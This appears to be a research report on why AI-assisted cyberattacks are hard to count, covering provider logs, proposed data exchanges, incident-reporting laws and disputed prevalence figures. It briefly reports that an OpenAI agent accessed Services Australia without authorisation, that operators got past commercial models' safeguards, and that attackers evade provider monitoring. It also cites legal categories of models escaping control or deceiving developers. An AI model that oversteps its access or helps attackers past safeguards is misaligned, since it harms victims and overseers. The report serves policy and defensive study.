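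Resellers also hide users. Criminals advertised a service called Xanthorox as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. A provider could mistake many of the service's customers for one person. Some attackers also register accounts automatically and move from one free trial to the next, so a provider could count one person many times. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" more or less interchangeably, but 832 accounts could belong to more or fewer than 832 attackers.

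A provider can also delete a record before anyone knows it matters. Suppose a company keeps unflagged conversations for 30 days and a victim discovers an intrusion after 45. If the classifier missed the attacker's requests, the company will have deleted them before the victim has a date and a server address to search for. Some business customers arrange for a provider not to keep their conversations at all. The cases that classifiers miss are therefore the hardest to recover later, and a study of flagged accounts can't measure how many there were.

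Finally, providers choose what to publish. A company may withhold a case to protect a victim or a police investigation, or to avoid teaching other attackers a useful technique. It may also prefer to publish a case in which it caught a sophisticated spy rather than one in which a criminal used its model for months undetected. Outsiders see only the published cases, so they can't tell how often each motive determined the choice.

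In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, suggests assuming that every attacker uses AI "in some capacity". This avoids the counting problem and is prudent for someone defending a network, but it would be useless as a label in a dataset because it would leave no attacks without AI for comparison.

### Will visibility shrink?

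*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that providers' logs will become less informative as attackers move to models they can run themselves. The paper gives three conditions, any one of which would be enough to cause this move: open-weight models offer similar value for money, safeguards make hosted models too restrictive, or most attacks don't need the best models available. An attacker could also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer or building better software around it.

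The third condition may be the closest to being met. In the Hindustan Times article *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Hultquist says that attackers are mostly going after known, unfixed flaws with greater speed and scale, which doesn't require a model to discover a new kind of attack. Safeguards are also getting stricter. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now automatically block requests for ransomware development or bulk data theft. Blocking prevents some harm, but it may also push attackers to models that no provider monitors.

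Evidence also suggests that attackers still want hosted models. They steal accounts and automate registration to get access. The people behind Xanthorox used commercial models, even though they had good reason to choose an open-weight model if one would have served their customers as well. As long as attackers keep seeking access to hosted models, providers will continue to have useful logs, though the names on the accounts will be less useful for identifying attackers.

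The argument seems right that providers will see a smaller share of attacks, but it is less certain that they will see fewer attacks. AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common, so providers may document more cases each year even as a growing proportion takes place outside their services. Sophisticated groups will probably be the first to stop using those services, since they can afford their own hardware and have the most to lose from being watched. The remaining cases would then increasingly involve attackers with less money or less caution.

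Relying on provider logs would distort comparisons between models as well as counts of attacks. If a hosted model and an open-weight model were equally useful to criminals, the hosted one would still appear in more recorded incidents because its provider keeps logs. Someone comparing benchmark scores with those incidents might conclude that the hosted model had caused more harm.

Evidence from victims' systems could partly make up for the missing logs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers are currently giving up stealth for speed, which leaves plenty of forensic traces. But Google expects them to become stealthier, so investigators can't rely on those traces.

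### A data exchange

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments set up an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange" to combine information from AI providers, cloud companies and others that run infrastructure for agents. The proposal is based on the Global Signal Exchange, through which organisations share signs of online scams. The new exchange would be most useful for checking benchmarks if it also linked providers' logs to incident responders' findings.

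Suppose a responder finds an unusual file name, a server address and the time of a theft in a victim's logs. The responder sends these to the exchange, and each participating provider searches its own records. One provider finds a conversation in which its model wrote that file to that address at that time. The provider reports the model version and the stages of the attack the model took part in, and the responder adds what the attacker stole and what the recovery cost. Neither the provider nor the responder could have produced the combined record alone. OpenAI and Hugging Face did something similar informally in July 2026, and identified the likely source of the attack four days after first contact.

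An exchange could also connect work that an attacker had split between providers. If two providers reported the same unusual server address, an analyst could link the activity each had seen.

Sharing logs could do considerable harm to privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their political views, and a government with broad access to the logs could search for journalists or dissidents as easily as for hackers. Attackers' conversations also contain other people's secrets. In the Mexican case, sharing the full GPT-4.1 transcript could expose taxpayers a second time. Penetration testers are also at risk because their requests resemble criminals' requests. If providers shared every suspicion, a mistake by one classifier could get a tester banned by several companies.

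Providers could avoid much of this by keeping the conversations and answering only whether a specific detail appears in them, with a court order required for anything more. They might compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, instead of the data itself. That works reasonably well for a long, unusual file but poorly for ordinary internet addresses. The older and still common address format allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can hash them all and find the match.

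Strict limits would also reduce what investigators learn. Searching only for rare details would protect innocent users from false matches, but it would miss attackers who used common tools and changed their servers often. Keeping logs longer would help responders who discover an intrusion late, but those logs would include millions of ordinary conversations. Of these measures, I would put narrow searches first.

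Providers may also be reluctant to take part, because confirming their model's role in a costly attack may invite a lawsuit. A voluntary exchange would therefore probably receive the least embarrassing cases. Governments could require providers to answer properly authorised queries, or protect them from some liability when they do. Even if every hosted provider took part, a search that found nothing would have to go into the dataset as "unknown", because the attacker might have used an open-weight model.

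## What incident reports ask for and leave out

An exchange between AI providers and incident responders could only match attacks that somebody had investigated and reported. Most of that work falls to victims, who have more urgent things to do. Lawmakers also designed the reporting rules mainly to warn other potential victims or inform investors, not to measure attackers' use of AI.

### From an intrusion to a dataset entry

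Suppose a ransomware gang uses a coding agent to break into a medium-sized manufacturer. Several people or organizations have to pass on an account of the incident before a researcher can use it to test a benchmark, and the information about AI can be lost at any step.

First, the company has to notice the intrusion. It will notice encrypted files, but it may never notice a thief who logs in with a valid password and copies the customer database. It then has to decide how far to investigate. If it has working backups and knows which password the gang stole, it may reasonably stop investigating.

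If the company hires incident responders, outsiders seldom see their report. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* recommends involving lawyers so that the assessment forms part of "a privileged internal investigation", which the company can usually keep out of court. The advice is sound, but a cautious lawyer may discourage responders from writing down a guess about AI involvement that they can't prove.

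The company's insurer and regulator normally get a shorter account. The insurer needs to know what the policy covers, and the regulator needs to know who is affected and whether the attack could spread. Finally, a researcher who adds the incident to a dataset can code only what the available account contains. The real rates are unknown, but if each of these five steps preserved the AI information in half of the cases that reached it, about 31 of every 1,000 AI-assisted intrusions would end up in a dataset with the right label.

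A victim has little reason to pay to find out whether an attacker used AI, because the answer rarely changes what the victim has to do. It must disconnect infected machines, reset passwords, fix the flaw that let the attacker in and restore its data, whether a person or a model entered the commands. Responders often charge by the hour, and the best evidence is probably on the attacker's server or in an AI company's logs, which responders can't access.

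Victims have more reason to pay to find out who attacked them than to find out whether the attacker used AI. Paying a ransom to a group under sanctions can be illegal, and many cyber insurance policies exclude acts of war, so the attacker's identity can affect how much money the victim gets or owes. Whether the attacker used AI seldom affects these amounts. A victim who wanted to sue an AI company would need to prove AI use, and responders who thought an agent was still active might cut off network access sooner. A company that had left a server unpatched for years might also want to blame a sophisticated AI, but it could do so without paying anyone to check.

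Many incidents never reach the authorities. Statistics Canada found that only about 10% of the businesses affected by cyber security incidents in 2017 reported them to the police. That figure is old and covers one country, and some of the incidents were presumably minor. CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, acknowledged in its 2024 proposal for mandatory reporting that "many incidents go unreported" and that some reports contain too little technical information to be of much use.

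### What victims have to report

The proposal would implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. CISA missed a legal deadline for the rule in October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that CISA missed another target in September and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, where it was still under review as of 11 November. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, but other organisations do so voluntarily.

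The proposed rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). They would have to report a "substantial" incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) counts an incident as substantial if, for example, it stops a company from delivering its services or causes a substantial loss of confidentiality. The definition applies "regardless of cause", so the use of AI would not affect whether the victim had to report the incident.

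The draft covers any hospital with at least 100 beds and any public water system serving more than 3,300 people, but it exempts many small businesses. That exemption is understandable, though it means CISA might never hear about small attacks in which nearly all the harm is uplift from AI.

Reports under the proposal would describe the flaws the attacker exploited, the victim's defences, and the attacker's tactics and techniques, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA already collects some similar information through its reporting form, which it updated on 9 November 2026. The new version has questions about malware, hacking, social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) and insiders. It also uses MITRE ATT&CK to describe what the victim observed, so that analysts can connect related attacks. MeriTalk's coverage mentions no separate question about AI.

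Since 2024, ATT&CK has listed obtaining AI tools among the techniques attackers use to prepare for an attack. But victims rarely observe that preparation. They are more likely to see an attacker move between machines or copy files, and ATT&CK's codes for those actions are the same whether a person, a script or a model carried them out. A victim could therefore complete the ATT&CK section accurately and leave out everything a benchmark researcher needs to know about the model.

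Three days is also very early to identify a model. Hugging Face had an excellent log of the July 2026 intrusion but still didn't know which model was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI supplied the answer, which took several weeks to settle. The proposed rule partly allows for late discoveries, because victims would have to send a supplemental report if they learned "substantial new or different information" (CISA, 2024). But a victim might argue that the name of the attacker's model isn't substantial.

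The proposed rule would also require organisations to keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These records could be more useful for AI attribution than the report itself. If an AI company discovered an attacker's account a year after an intrusion, the victim would still have logs to compare with the account's transcripts.

CIRCIA requires CISA to publish anonymised, aggregated findings every quarter. These could show how common a technique is, but not whether attacks that used a particular model did more harm. CISA must also look for ways academic researchers could use the data. Controlled access to individual records would be far more useful for checking benchmarks than the quarterly summaries.

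American companies listed on a stock exchange already have a separate duty to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects on the business, but they can leave out technical details that would hamper their response. These filings can be a good source on harm because they identify the victim and sometimes estimate the cost. But the form has no question about AI, and many investors would care more about three weeks of lost production than about whether a person or an AI wrote the malware.

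The European Union's NIS2 directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. They must send a national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is normally due a month after the notification and must cover the type of threat or the probable root cause. The directive doesn't require victims to say whether AI was involved. They could mention it in the final report, but they are more likely to give an unpatched server or a stolen password as the root cause. Every three months, national authorities send anonymised, aggregated summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

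### What AI companies have to report

The EU and two American states have separate reporting rules for AI companies. An AI company filing a report would at least know which model was involved, which victims usually don't. But these rules cover only certain kinds of serious harm, and a company may never learn of harm its model contributed to.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or in running power networks, to report to national authorities. A criminal's misuse of a general-purpose coding model fits more naturally under Article 55.

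In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) set out the Act's definition of a serious incident. It includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, which might cover the theft of personal data. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) consider this last part impractical. Somebody would first have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what counts as a breach of each, and work out how a breach would appear in a developer's data.

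California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, a model escaping control and causing death or injury, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition.

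The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach affecting 10,000 people would fall below it even if it caused documented psychological harm. The Mexican government breaches involved far more people but would probably fall below it too, because nobody has reported deaths or damage on that scale.

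Gomez and colleagues also found that most of these duties apply only after harm has occurred, but developers often see only what happened before the harm. The researchers argue that developers should have to report a few especially dangerous events, such as help with a biological weapon, without waiting for evidence of harm. International health rules already work this way for smallpox, requiring countries to report even a single case.

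Gomez and colleagues wrote eight reporting criteria and applied them to ten real and hypothetical cases to see which incidents they would catch. The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored cyber-espionage case in which investigators already knew that AI was involved. But the first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor, and cases that fail it are not assessed further. An intrusion that nobody had checked for AI involvement would presumably be excluded at that step, however much harm it caused.

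Small attacks with a common cause can also go unreported. The Zerofot credential thefts had 1,742 victims, but the typical victim may have lost too little to trigger any mandatory report. SB 53's catastrophe threshold applies to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up related ones. European financial firms, by contrast, must combine technology incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule for AI companies could help, since a provider may see one account attacking hundreds of victims who don't know about each other.

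These rules can easily produce two records of the same attack that nobody connects. Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to break into a French hospital. The hospital reports the stolen password, the encrypted machines and the cancelled operations to a French authority. Two weeks later, the model's provider bans the account. It learns from the news that a hospital was affected, so it reports a serious incident to the AI Office. The provider's report, which identifies the model, has no case number in common with the hospital's, which describes the harm.

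If the victim were a small shop instead, it might not have to report anything, and the provider might have no evidence of serious harm. In that case, neither would create an official record. A record would be even less likely if the attacker used an open-weight model.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Publication | Does it cover AI involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed) | Critical infrastructure organisations to CISA | Substantial incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Quarterly anonymised summaries | No separate question in published descriptions |
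| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies to the SEC | Material incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | Public filing | No |
| NIS2 | Organisations in covered sectors to national authorities or response teams | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then about a month | Anonymised summaries to ENISA | No separate question |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems to national authorities | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish | Yes, for the reporter's own system |
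| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models to the AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No duty to publish | Yes, for the provider's own model |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers to California | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Individual reports need not be public | Yes, for the developer's own model |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers to New York | Same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours | Individual reports need not be public | Yes, for the developer's own model |

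*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two kinds of AI Act report go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine them. Adding NIS2 reports would be a larger task, but it would do more for benchmark validation because victims file those reports.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA to study the causes of major incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could look at both sides of an attack. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings, which might make companies more willing to talk. But the board would need a majority vote to open each investigation, so it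 would probably produce detailed records of only a few very large incidents, and checking a benchmark also requires records of ordinary ones.

### The delay at Services Australia

Even when the attacker is an AI company's own agent, the victim may not find out for months. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's welfare payments and public health insurance. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

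Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to become aware, depending on which day in August it found out, and the government heard 10 to 40 days later. A shorter deadline for AI companies could have reduced only the second period. A deadline for victims would not have reduced either, because a deadline like CIRCIA's runs from when the victim reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

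SB 53 might not have required a report to California, because unauthorised access to a government agency doesn't by itself meet any of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident. The delay could also have destroyed evidence. A victim that kept detailed logs for only 60 days would have deleted its logs from 18 June before anyone told it to look.

Researchers who compiled a dataset in July could not have included the AI-involved incident at Services Australia. They would have had to add it in September, and any analysis they had already published would still have left it out. A low count of AI cases for recent months may therefore partly reflect cases that victims and AI companies have not yet discovered or disclosed.

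### Coding schemes and incident databases

Researchers who want to compare thousands of incidents need a common way to describe them. One such scheme is Verizon's Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), which the company uses for its annual report on breaches. A coder records who acted, what they did, what they did it to, and whether the victim's data lost confidentiality, integrity or availability.

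A coder using VERIS could correctly record the LAMEHUG campaign as the work of an outside attacker, probably state-backed, who used phishing and malware to steal documents from officials' computers. That record would omit the language model, because none of the four main VERIS questions covers whether the attacker used AI. Organisations can add their own fields, and VERIS already allows "unknown" as an answer, so there is no technical barrier to recording AI use. But organisations might define these fields differently, which would make their results hard to combine.

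AI incident databases have the reverse problem, because they include only cases that somebody has already connected with AI. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is "implicated". The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, but it also lists hazards, which is why it includes the PromptLock prototype. These databases are useful for finding cases, but they can't provide a comparison group of attacks without AI.

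Both databases depend heavily on news. Sidhu and colleagues report that the OECD finds incidents by monitoring reputable media, while the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public and encourages contributors with a leaderboard. A company that quietly pays a ransom is therefore unlikely to appear in either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, such databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English. The Aur0ra victims that Reuters identified could plausibly appear in one, but they would be missing if no journalist had noticed the attack.

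Mengesha and colleagues argue that a count of recorded incidents mixes three different things:

*recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harmful incidents per use × share of those incidents that get into the database*

If attackers use AI twice as often and journalists become twice as likely to report the results, the number of reported cases quadruples even though each use is no more harmful. The researchers therefore recommend estimating use and harm separately. They also recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude, which seems wise for many questions about attackers.

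Entries in these databases also vary widely in how many cases they cover. In a test on conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 2 fully matching entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries covered two cases of harm, while the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025, because some summarised large numbers of conversations. A cyber researcher would face the same problem with Zerofot, which could be counted as one operation or as 1,742 victims.

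More detailed articles wouldn't solve all of this, because the necessary evidence is often private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public databases usually lack information such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. It recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make these available to investigators. This would help a great deal with accidents involving a company's own agents. It would help much less when a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own machine, because the criminal is then the deployer who would have to keep and share the records.

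### A minimal AI field

Victims' reports could be much more useful if they included one more question about whether the attacker used an AI model to prepare or carry out the incident. The question would need four possible answers.

- **Used:** there is direct evidence, such as a transcript that matches the victim's logs, malware that queried a model during the attack, or confirmation from the model's provider.
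- **Suspected:** there are only indirect signs, such as the style of the code or sensible reactions to unexpected errors.
- **No evidence found:** someone looked for signs of AI and found none.
- **Not examined:** nobody looked.

The wording matters because "Did this incident involve AI?" could also refer to an attack on the victim's own chatbot. Many organisations are now working on that separate problem. For example, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop where more than 400 participants discussed how to investigate and report incidents in AI systems. An attack can involve both the attacker's use of AI and the victim's AI systems, as when malware uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine, but a dataset needs to distinguish the two.

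Under this scheme, LAMEHUG would count as "used". The eight-minute cloud intrusion that Sysdig reported would be "suspected", because the public evidence is indirect. If Hugging Face had direct evidence of an agent in its recovered logs, it could have answered "used" on 16 July and listed the model as unknown. The manufacturer that restored its backups and went back to work would answer "not examined".

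The last two answers need to be separate because, if a form has only a box to tick when AI was involved, an empty box could mean either that responders searched carefully and found nothing or that nobody thought about it. An answer of "no evidence found" can't rule out AI use, but a researcher at least knows that somebody checked.

People who answer "used" or "suspected" should also choose the kind of evidence from a short list and give the model and version if they know them. Regulators should ask again when a case closes, because few victims will know much in the first 72 hours. NIS2's final report would be a natural place to ask. The form should keep the date of each answer, so that researchers can tell whether an investigation found no AI involvement or hadn't yet had time to find any.

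Recording uncertainty in this way has precedents. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification used with the AI Incident Database that marks the cause of a failure as "known" or "potential". They also mention a proposal for reporters to label an incident's dates as known, estimated or unknown.

Companies will object to another question. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that they have already complained that the CIRCIA proposal would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents and collect sensitive information. CISA may also be reluctant to add a question, since it updated its own form partly to cut duplicate ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). But a victim who had not looked for AI could answer in a few seconds. The rule should say that nobody has to investigate AI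 use just to fill in the field. Otherwise, a small hospital might spend money on attribution that it needs to restore its systems.

The more serious objection is that reports would contain guesses. After a month of headlines about AI attacks, responders may start attributing any tidy script to AI, and "suspected" reports would rise even if attackers had changed nothing. Victims who don't want to look careless would also blame AI too readily. Asking what kind of evidence supports each answer would discourage some of this, and researchers could exclude cases that rest only on coding style. Regulators could also pay independent responders to examine a random sample of reports in depth, including some marked "not examined", and publish how often this changed the answer.

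## Why published shares of AI-enabled attacks disagree

Victims' reports do not yet include a question about AI, so estimates of how common AI-enabled attacks are have to come from surveys, complaint counts and analysts' lists. These estimates range from about 2% to more than 80%, mostly because they differ in which events are counted, what evidence of AI use is accepted and what total the count is divided by.

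### Asking victims

According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, attackers used AI in 16% of breaches. They used AI-written phishing or other messages in 37% of those cases and deepfakes (fake audio or video of real people) in 35%. The Ponemon Institute, sponsored by IBM, studied 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025 and interviewed 3,470 people with first-hand knowledge of the breaches, including security chiefs, finance managers and IT staff.

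The survey's respondents should know what their organisation lost, but they can only know what tools the attacker used if somebody found out. A deepfake is fairly easy to recognise afterwards, because the company can ask its real chief executive whether she made the call. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot helped to write a piece of malware. The survey therefore probably picks up deepfakes better than most other uses of AI.

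IBM reports that 8% of organisations were unsure whether their breach involved an attack on their own AI systems, and 11% were unsure whether it involved AI tools that staff used without permission. It gives no such figure for attackers' use of AI, which victims presumably know less about. The 84% of breaches not recorded as involving attackers' use of AI may therefore include many in which nobody looked for it.

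A year later, IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reported that the AI-enabled share of malicious breaches had risen by 56%. The survey covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

As worded, the two figures have different denominators. The 2025 figure is a share of all breaches, but only 51% of the organisations in that survey had suffered a malicious or criminal attack. Human error and IT failures caused the other breaches. If attackers used AI in 16% of all breaches, their share of the malicious ones would be nearly twice as high:

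*AI share of malicious breaches in 2025 = 16% ÷ 51% = about 31%*

On this reading, the share fell from 31% to 25%. But 16% multiplied by 1.56 is 25%, so IBM seems to have calculated the increase by comparing the two headline figures directly. That would be correct if the 2025 figure was a share of malicious breaches that IBM had mislabelled. The press release doesn't explain the change in wording, so the 56% is an unreliable measure of growth.

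Later accounts change the denominator again. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) applies the global figure to all organisations, while eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* applies it to organisations that experienced a malicious attack. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) drops the word "malicious" and attributes one in four data breaches to attackers using AI. If about half of breaches were malicious in 2026 too, the share of all breaches would be closer to one in eight.

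IBM also reports that AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches overall. This difference may have causes other than AI uplift. The AI-enabled breaches were all malicious, whereas the overall average presumably includes accidents, which tend to cost less. In the 2025 survey, breaches that began with a system error or an employee's mistake cost about $3.6 million, against $4.8 million for those that began with phishing. AI-enabled attacks were also concentrated in financial services and energy, and the average financial services breach cost $6.3 million. An organisation that has lost more money also has more reason to pay for an investigation that might find AI. In 2025, the difference between AI-enabled breaches and the average was only $50,000.

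Even if this survey were accurate, it would provide little evidence about most hacking benchmarks. IBM lists deepfake impersonation as the most common type of AI-enabled attack in 2026, at 45%, followed by malware at 19% and phishing at 17%. If 51% of the 602 breaches were malicious, as in the previous survey, about 77 would have been AI-enabled, and only about 15 would have involved AI-enabled malware.

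### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's figures come from online crime reports that the public and businesses submit to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The centre's report for 2025 was the first in its nearly 25-year history to include a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives totals of more than 1 million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, so complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

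Investment fraud accounted for most of the losses. Mengesha and colleagues cite about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. These were about 6% of the roughly 73,000 investment-fraud complaints.

The FBI's AI figures count what victims noticed and reported. Someone who spent three months exchanging messages with a scammer may not know that a language model wrote half of them. The FBI acknowledges that its figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. SecureWorld calls the $893 million total "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right, but the total may also include frauds that didn't use AI. For example, someone who invested in a fake AI company, or in a trading program that supposedly used AI, might mention AI in their complaint.

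A different counting rule would produce a very different share from the same complaints. Mengesha and colleagues note that about 62,000 of the investment-fraud complaints concerned cryptocurrency scams of a type the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Counting all of these as AI-enabled would raise the share from 6% to 85%. The 6% figure leaves out any AI use that victims didn't recognise, while the 85% figure is correct only if every scam of that type used AI.

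Neither share measures intrusions. Most of the AI-related losses came from people who were persuaded to hand over their own money, which requires no hacking.

### Labelling the gang instead of the attack

The highest figure comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management. The paper attributes 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware incidents, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Siegel and Zeijlemaker were at MIT, and their two co-authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

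That label describes the gang, so every attack by a listed gang counted as AI-enabled, whether or not anyone had found AI in it. LockBit alone contributed 815 attacks.

The incidents weren't a sample of all ransomware attacks either. Siegel and colleagues list ten gangs in a table, and those gangs' 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811. Without two of the gangs, Play and Medusa, the total is exactly 2,272. The 80% therefore appears to be the share of the ten gangs' attacks that came from the other eight. The table's heading describes all ten as associated with AI, which would have made the share 100%.

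There was little evidence for calling most of the eight gangs AI-enabled. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which accounted for three-quarters of the supposedly AI-enabled attacks, Siegel and colleagues cite advisories from CISA. According to *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025), none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. For Akira, the source is a web page predicting that the gang would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period that the paper covers. The evidence for FunkSec is better, because the paper cites a Check Point Research report about the gang's use of AI, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or less than 3%.

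Siegel and colleagues also count ordinary automation as AI. They describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. They present Conti as an example of AI-powered reconnaissance because it scanned networks for backups and deleted them, but a program following fixed instructions can do this.

The 80.83% figure spread for months before the paper came under heavy criticism. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) described it as the share of attacks "powered by artificial intelligence", although the paper based its calculation on gangs. In late October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports. MIT Sloan then removed the paper from its website and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware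 gave misleading picture*.

Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's main argument, that incident responders still mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched devices behind attacks. This is a good reason to reject the claim that AI drives most ransomware, but it doesn't show how many gangs use AI at all. If a gang has a chatbot write its ransom note and then logs in with a stolen password, responders will record the password. The 80% figure has no sound basis, and the share of ransomware attacks with some AI involvement in 2024 remains unknown.

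The table lists these figures alongside the best estimate from the Barracuda email study, the only one of the five with a measured error rate.

| Figure | Who or what identified AI | Share of what | What counted as AI use | How reliable is the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (IBM, 2025) | Staff of 600 breached organisations | Breaches | Reported use by the attacker | Depends on what staff knew |
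| 25% (IBM, 2026) | Staff of 602 breached organisations | Malicious breaches | Reported use by the attacker | Depends on what staff knew |
| About 2% (FBI, 2025) | People who filed complaints | Complaints of online crime | A reference to AI in the complaint | Depends on what victims noticed |
| 80.83% (Siegel and colleagues) | Researchers' list of gangs | Ten gangs' attacks in 2024 | Any attack by a listed gang | Little evidence for most gangs |
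| At least 51% (email study, April 2025) | Detection software | Spam emails | Text that resembles AI writing | Tested on emails from before ChatGPT |

### When any use counts

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the trend in AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms and concluded that public data could not support an answer. Their framework, which they designed for all kinds of harm from AI, starts with a precise question. The analyst has to specify who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful events to count and over what period. The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the rates:

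*harm per exposure = number of harmful events ÷ number of opportunities for harm*

The framework classes the trend as "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "receding" if both are falling. The trend is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising. If the evidence is too weak to establish either direction, the trend is "unclassifiable".

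The method works well for self-driving cars because American regulators collect crash reports and the industry publishes mileage. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles. Incidents per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

The cyber case compared how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches because of AI-enabled attacks in the year to October 2024 and the year to October 2025. Any use of AI in support of an attack counted. Incident databases contained only a handful of matching cases. Verizon's annual reports covered far more breaches, but neither Verizon nor any other available source recorded whether AI was involved in breaches at financial firms.

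Verizon's totals also moved in opposite directions. Breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, while those at large firms fell from 117 to 50. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall is probably noise, partly because different organisations contribute data to Verizon each year. They also point out that the size of most breached firms was unknown, including 892 of the 1,300 in the second year. If 67 of those 892 were large, the second year's count of large firms would match the first year's 117, though some firms of unknown size in the first year were presumably large too.

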